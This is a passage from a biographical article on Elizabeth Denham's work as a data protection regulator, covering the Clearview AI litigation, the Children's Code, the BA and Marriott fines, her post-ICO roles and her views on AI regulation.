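She also called for a binding code of practice. The High Court had ruled a month earlier that South Wales Police's use of the technology was lawful, and Denham warned other forces not to treat this as blanket permission. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in August 2020, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

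Her second opinion, in June 2021, covered shops, venues and other organisations. They had to show that less intrusive methods would not work, and could not justify the cameras just because they were cheaper or more convenient. None of the organisations her office had finished investigating could fully justify using the technology, and all stopped using it or dropped their plans to.

Clearview AI, an American company, had copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold searches of them, mostly to police. On 29 November 2021, the day before she left office, Denham announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million and a provisional order to stop processing British people's data. Her successor, John Edwards, cut the fine to about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered Clearview to delete the data.

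Clearview has argued ever since that the UK regulator has no power over it. The law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal ruled for Clearview because its customers were foreign police and government agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

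The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal on 19–21 October 2026. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also claimed that the law does not cover services to foreign governments. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, replied that only governments themselves can claim such an exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

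The court appears not to have given judgment by early December 2026. In the five years since Denham's announcement, the case has been entirely about jurisdiction, so even if the regulator wins, the lower tribunal still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine should stand.

### The Children's Code

Denham told Serious Privacy that she was proudest of the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code. The 2018 Act required her to write it. It contains 15 standards for apps, games, social media and other online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including services meant for adults.

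One standard requires services to give children a high level of privacy by default unless there is a compelling reason not to, taking account of the child's best interests. On a social network, for example, strangers should not be able to see a child's profile unless the child chooses to make it public. Defaults matter because many people never change their settings. The standard also reverses the opt-out approach that Denham had found at Facebook in 2009.

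Another standard bars services from undermining those defaults with "nudge techniques", which are designs that steer children towards giving up unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings. One example is a large, bright "yes" button beside a small, faint "no".

The regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a service has broken data protection law, but breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Technology companies and news publishers had objected that an early draft would force websites to check everyone's age. The final code lets a service apply the standards to all its users instead of checking their ages. Denham said she still had "the scars on my back" from promoting the code.

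The code took effect in September 2020, with a year for companies to adapt. In the summer of 2021, Instagram began making new accounts for younger teenagers private by default, and YouTube turned off autoplay for users under 18. The timing suggests the code influenced these changes, although the companies were also under pressure from American politicians. Denham left three months after the transition year ended, so she had little time to enforce the code.

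### Fines, advertising and the pandemic

The most common criticism of Denham was that she did not use her new powers enough. In July 2019 she announced that she intended to fine British Airways £183.4 million and Marriott £99.2 million. Attackers had stolen payment details from the airline's customers and had broken into the reservation system of a hotel group that Marriott later bought. In October 2020 she fined British Airways £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million.

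| | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed fine, July 2019 | £183.4m | £99.2m |
| Starting point in the final decision | £30m | £28m |
| Reduction for cooperation and other mitigating factors | £6m | £5.6m |
| Reduction for the effects of the pandemic | £4m | £4m |
| Final fine, October 2020 | £20m | £18.4m |

The pandemic therefore explains only a small part of the cuts, most of which came from a much lower starting point. British Airways had objected that the ICO based its proposed fine on an unpublished draft procedure that tied fines to turnover, and Denham did not rely on that procedure in her final decision. Supporters could say that she listened to the companies' arguments and set fines that neither appealed. But that would make the original figures look like a mistake, and announcing them publicly made the final fines seem like a retreat.

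They were still 40 and 37 times the old maximum. They also made up more than 90% of the £42 million in fines the ICO imposed in 2020–21, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO issued £42m in fines last year; £29m is still unpaid*. Both companies were paying in annual instalments.

Online advertising was a clearer case of inaction. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction can send details about that person to hundreds of companies, which bid to show an advertisement. In June 2019 the ICO reported that this system was unlawfully using sensitive data, such as health data, and gave the industry six months to improve. In May 2020 it paused the investigation, saying it did not want to put undue pressure on any industry during the pandemic. It resumed the investigation in January 2021. The Open Rights Group, whose director had complained about the auctions in 2018, objected that the ICO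 had found widespread illegality and done nothing to stop it. The pandemic was a reasonable ground for delay, but the ICO had taken no formal action in the ten months before it.

Critics also thought she was too close to the government during the pandemic. England's contact tracing programme began in May 2020 without the privacy assessment the law required. The government admitted this in July, after the Open Rights Group threatened to sue. A cross-party group of MPs urged Denham to use her enforcement powers. The ICO replied that it was acting as a "critical friend", because early advice could fix problems while the programme was running. That may have been practical in an emergency, but it left the ICO judging a programme it had advised on.

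She was firmer in July 2021, when she opened a formal investigation into the use of private email and messaging accounts at the Department of Health and Social Care. As in British Columbia, she was concerned that officials could keep public business out of the public record.

The Information Commission, which has a board instead of a single commissioner, replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026 and took over its powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

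## What has Denham done internationally and since leaving the UK post?

From October 2018 until 2021, while she ran the ICO, Denham chaired the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, the worldwide association of data protection authorities. It has more than 130 members, according to *Elizabeth Denham*, a biography on the website of Baker McKenzie, the law firm she later joined.

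The association has little formal power. Its members meet once a year and vote on non-binding declarations and resolutions. The chair leads the executive committee and speaks for the members between meetings, but cannot make an authority open an investigation or a company change its practices.

The members adopted a Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence in Brussels in October 2018. It calls for AI systems to be fair and intelligible, for designers to build in privacy from the start, and for organisations to remain accountable for the effects of their systems. It also created a permanent working group on AI. The French, Italian and EU authorities wrote the declaration, and Denham became chair only at the meeting where the members adopted it, so she can take little credit for it as chair.

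The main change under Denham came in 2019, when the association became the Global Privacy Assembly. The new name reflected a plan for members to work together all year, not only at an annual conference. Denham had said on The LawBytes Podcast's *It's Time to Modernize the Laws* (2019) that she expected the association to focus more on global privacy standards. No binding standard followed, and the assembly had no means of imposing one.

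The post probably mattered more to the ICO after Brexit, because the office lost its seat on the European Data Protection Board, where EU regulators agree how to apply the GDPR. Denham told Serious Privacy that her experience on that board had been "bittersweet".

### The move to Baker McKenzie

Denham left the ICO on 30 November 2021. Two days later, according to The Global Legal Post, the international law firm Baker McKenzie announced that she would join its data and technology team in January as a part-time consultant. She would advise clients on data protection and trends in technology regulation.

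The firm had represented Facebook against the ICO in the Cambridge Analytica case, in which Denham imposed the £500,000 fine. In Computer Weekly's *UK privacy chief denies conflict of interest in new role*, Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect objected that nobody should be able to regulate companies one day and perhaps help them avoid regulation the next. Estelle Massé of the digital rights group Access Now asked whether Denham had discussed the job while her office was investigating the firm's clients, and whether anyone had told ICO staff about possible conflicts.

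Part of the Facebook settlement was also secret. In January 2021 an MP asked Denham whether Facebook had contacted the ICO about the app audit Mark Zuckerberg had promised the US Senate. Her agreement with the company prevented her from answering in public, but she offered to answer in private.

At the time, UK ministers and civil servants had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before taking outside jobs, but this rule did not apply to Denham because the Information Commissioner was neither. The ICO told Computer Weekly that there were no restrictions on the work a former commissioner could do. However, section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for current and former commissioners to disclose confidential information from the job without lawful authority.

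Denham called it "completely valid" to ask whether there was a conflict but said there was none. She and the firm promised that she would not contact or make representations to the ICO, her old office, for at least a year. The ICO said it had identified no conflict.

In October 2021 Denham had complained to the BBC that technology companies' "deep pockets" created an "inequity of arms" when regulators faced them in court. Computer Weekly asked whether her new job would add to that imbalance. She said it would not, and that the firm's clients would make better-informed decisions if they knew what a former regulator thought of their plans, especially their plans for complying with the Children's Code.

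These answers address leaks and lobbying, but not Massé's question about timing. Computer Weekly printed replies from Denham, the firm and the ICO, but none gave the date when the job talks began. A duty of confidentiality also does not stop a former commissioner from using her general knowledge of how the office chooses cases and negotiates, which is presumably much of her value to a law firm. However, there is no public evidence that the job influenced any of her decisions. The Facebook case had ended two years earlier, and Facebook had paid the full fine.

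The stronger criticism is of the rules, which let the head of a major regulator take such a job without outside review. The ICO faced similar complaints in 2025 when Stephen Bonner, a deputy commissioner, left for TikTok. The office had fined TikTok £12.7 million and recently opened another investigation into it, according to The Record's *TikTok recruits senior UK privacy regulator as it battles fine and investigation*.

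### Charity, academic and think-tank roles

Denham told Computer Weekly that she planned a "portfolio career". The table lists her main posts since she left the ICO.

| Post | Start | Function | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant, Baker McKenzie | January 2022 | Advises clients on data and technology | The firm still lists her |
| Trustee, 5Rights Foundation | January 2022 | Helps govern a children's digital rights charity | On the charity register in May 2025 |
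| Director, International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) | 2022 | Sits on the board of a professional body | Term listed as 2022–2026 |
| Adviser, Oxford Internet Institute | October 2022 | Sits on the advisory board of a university department | Listed with no end date |
| Chief strategist, Information Accountability Foundation | 2023 | Develops policy on data governance | Unclear |
| Member, then chair, Jersey Data Protection Authority | May 2023; chair from October 2024 | Oversees the island's regulator and decides on fines | Term as chair runs to October 2028 |

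5Rights campaigns for online services that are safe for children. The Charity Commission's register entry, *5Rights Foundation*, dates Denham's appointment from 1 January 2022, although 5Rights Foundation (2022) announced it in April. In October 2022, she urged Canada in the Globe and Mail to adopt protections like those in the Children's Code. She told Serious Privacy that companies should have the duty to protect children, because older teenagers need some independence and do not want their parents watching them. Oxford Internet Institute's *Elizabeth Denham* does not detail her work as an adviser there.

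The Information Accountability Foundation brings together regulators, companies and policymakers. Denham had joined it by September 2023, when Osler's *Monthly Privacy Call* (2023) advertised her as a speaker, and IAPP's *Elizabeth Denham* dates the role from that year. On Serious Privacy, she described the foundation as a non-profit think tank that neither lobbies nor campaigns, though her interviewer compared it with "other industry groups". She wanted it to do more in the Middle East, Asia and Africa, and to work on data governance generally, starting with AI.

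### Jersey

Denham returned to regulation on 1 May 2023 as one of three new members of the Jersey Data Protection Authority. She was still working for Baker McKenzie, a role the authority disclosed in its announcement and still lists in its biography of her.

The authority is a board that meets at least four times a year. The Information Commissioner, Paul Vane, runs its 18-person office, which handles complaints and decides whether an organisation has broken the law. The board has delegated most of its powers to Vane, but by law it must decide for itself whether to fine an organisation or issue a public statement about it. Denham therefore has much less personal power than she had in the UK.

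The chair of the Jersey Data Protection Authority became vacant in 2024, when Jacob Kohnstamm's term was ending. Nine people applied, two of them Jersey residents, and a panel interviewed three, according to States of Jersey's *Jersey Data Protection Authority* (2024). Two of the four panel members were Denham's colleagues on the authority's board, though the Jersey Appointments Commission oversaw the process. The other two were a senior official from the island's economy department and an independent member from Jersey Water. The minister appointed Denham for four years from 28 October 2024. The States of Jersey document gives 27 October 2028 as the end of her term, while Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *Elizabeth Denham CBE* gives 31 October.

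Jersey began hosting the Global Privacy Assembly's annual conference the day after Denham became chair. In *Annual Report 2024*, she called this "a huge honour" for the island. Most of the preparation took place under Kohnstamm, whose term the government had extended for that purpose.

Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report* covers her first full year. Complaints rose from 86 in 2024 to 135, and half of them came from people who had asked for their own data and received nothing or only part of it. Of the complaints it closed, the office found a breach in 27% and declined to investigate 57%, as the law allows in some circumstances. The board issued six public statements, two of them with fines:

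- Star-Delta Electrical Services paid £4,000. It had tried to shame a client on social media by posting images of the client's and their partner's faces on the bodies of rats, when it could have used the small debts court.
- JRSY Laser paid £500. Its director had shared an employee's information with other staff, after the authority had warned the company about vindictive behaviour and threats to release data.

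The sums are far smaller than the £20 million that Denham fined British Airways, but these were local businesses. A bigger weakness is that the authority cannot use its strongest penalty, a fine, against public bodies. It said that it might have fined the island's financial regulator and financial ombudsman for their breaches if they had been private organisations. In 2025, five organisations that had already faced enforcement action drew another complaint. Three of them, which accounted for 80% of the repeat cases, were part of the Jersey government and so could not be fined.

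It also skipped its annual review of its own effectiveness, saying new members needed time to settle in, though only one joined that year. Denham attended all four board meetings and gave Vane and his staff "full credit" for the year's achievements. She was still chair on 25 March 2026, according to the Jersey Data Protection Authority's *Meeting No. 38 of the JDPA* (2026).

The authority's priorities for 2026–2028 are children's privacy, cyber security and AI, beginning with the tools employers use to recruit and manage staff. Vane wants employers to test these tools for bias, keep a person meaningfully involved, and tell staff when and why software influences decisions about them.

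### What Denham has said about AI since 2021

Denham made similar points in her own name in *Privacy has gone mainstream*, a profile in her old university's UBC Magazine. She said AI was moving from predicting behaviour to "nudging our behaviour" in ways that threaten people's ability to decide for themselves. For example, a video service might predict that a viewer will watch another clip and then arrange the screen to make sure she does.

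She also asked whether machines would decide people's social benefits, their children's education and the news they receive. She said AI was spreading faster than the laws that keep a "human in the loop" (a person who can check and overrule what a system proposes), and that governments needed to act urgently.

This remedy suits some of her examples better than others. An official can review a benefits decision before it takes effect, although the review achieves little if the official approves whatever the software recommends. Nobody can review every item selected for a news feed, so the protection has to be part of the feed's design, as with the Children's Code's rule against nudge techniques.

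Denham has continued to speak about accountability, the subject of guidance she wrote with other Canadian regulators in 2012. In November 2023 she told Serious Privacy that it was "back in style", citing laws in California and Colorado that require companies to be ready to demonstrate compliance. She expected AI rules to likewise require companies to prove that their controls work, and said a "tick box exercise" would not be enough.

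The interviewer was Paul Breitbarth, who sits with Denham on the Jersey board. He recalled that as a Dutch regulator he had suspected companies would claim to be accountable without doing the work, though he had since come to see the value of accountability. The case of British Columbia's car insurer had shown that his suspicion was reasonable.

Breitbarth also asked how small companies would cope. Denham admitted that this had always been a problem and was hardest for one-person start-ups. She thought the EU's AI Act would help because it places duties on companies throughout the supply chain. She also thought large companies and professions such as accountancy should help smaller businesses comply.

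When he asked about the main challenge for data protection professionals over the next five years, she chose "upskilling". She thought they already had many of the tools needed to govern AI, but that they would also need to understand the technology and the business using it, because AI raised concerns well beyond data protection. The answer is sensible, though she did not say which problems their existing tools cannot handle.

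Denham has also argued that regulators need to cooperate, since one AI product can raise questions of privacy, competition and consumer protection at once. In June 2022 she and Konrad von Finckenstein, a former head of Canada's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, called for closer collaboration among the country's digital regulators. She returned to the subject in April 2026 in a 41-minute conversation with Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's privacy commissioner. The outline of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Data regulation then and now* (2026) lists AI and the need for regulators to collaborate in one segment, which appears to last about eight minutes. CastFox's *Info Matters* describes the rest as a wider discussion of international standards and the future of data governance.

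Denham's remarks on AI mostly concern personal data and decisions about individuals. She appears not to have publicly addressed loss of control, the possibility that people could become unable to correct or shut down an advanced AI system. The UBC profile, the Serious Privacy interview and the outline of the Ontario episode do not mention it. Her "human in the loop" is someone who checks a decision about a person's benefits or schooling, which is a different safeguard from keeping control of a system that resists correction.

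### Honours

Denham became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in the 2019 New Year Honours for services to protecting information, according to the official list. The States of Jersey and Baker McKenzie word the reason differently.

| Year | Honour | Awarded by | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Distinguished alumna award | University of British Columbia's archives and information school | Work in archives, access and privacy |
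| 2013 | Diamond Jubilee Medal | Canadian honours system | Service as an officer of British Columbia's legislature |
| 2016 | Grace-Pépin Award | Canada's information commissioners | Advocacy of access to information |
| 2018 | First place, DataIQ 100 | DataIQ | Influence in data-driven business |
| 2019 | CBE | British Crown | Services to protecting information |
| 2020 | Society Medal | BCS, the UK's computing institute | Investigation of data use in political campaigns |
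| 2022 | Honorary doctorate of laws | University of Victoria | International contributions to privacy and access |

Denham chaired the Global Privacy Assembly until 2021. In 2022 she joined the board of the IAPP and received its Privacy Leadership Award and the assembly's Giovanni Buttarelli Award.
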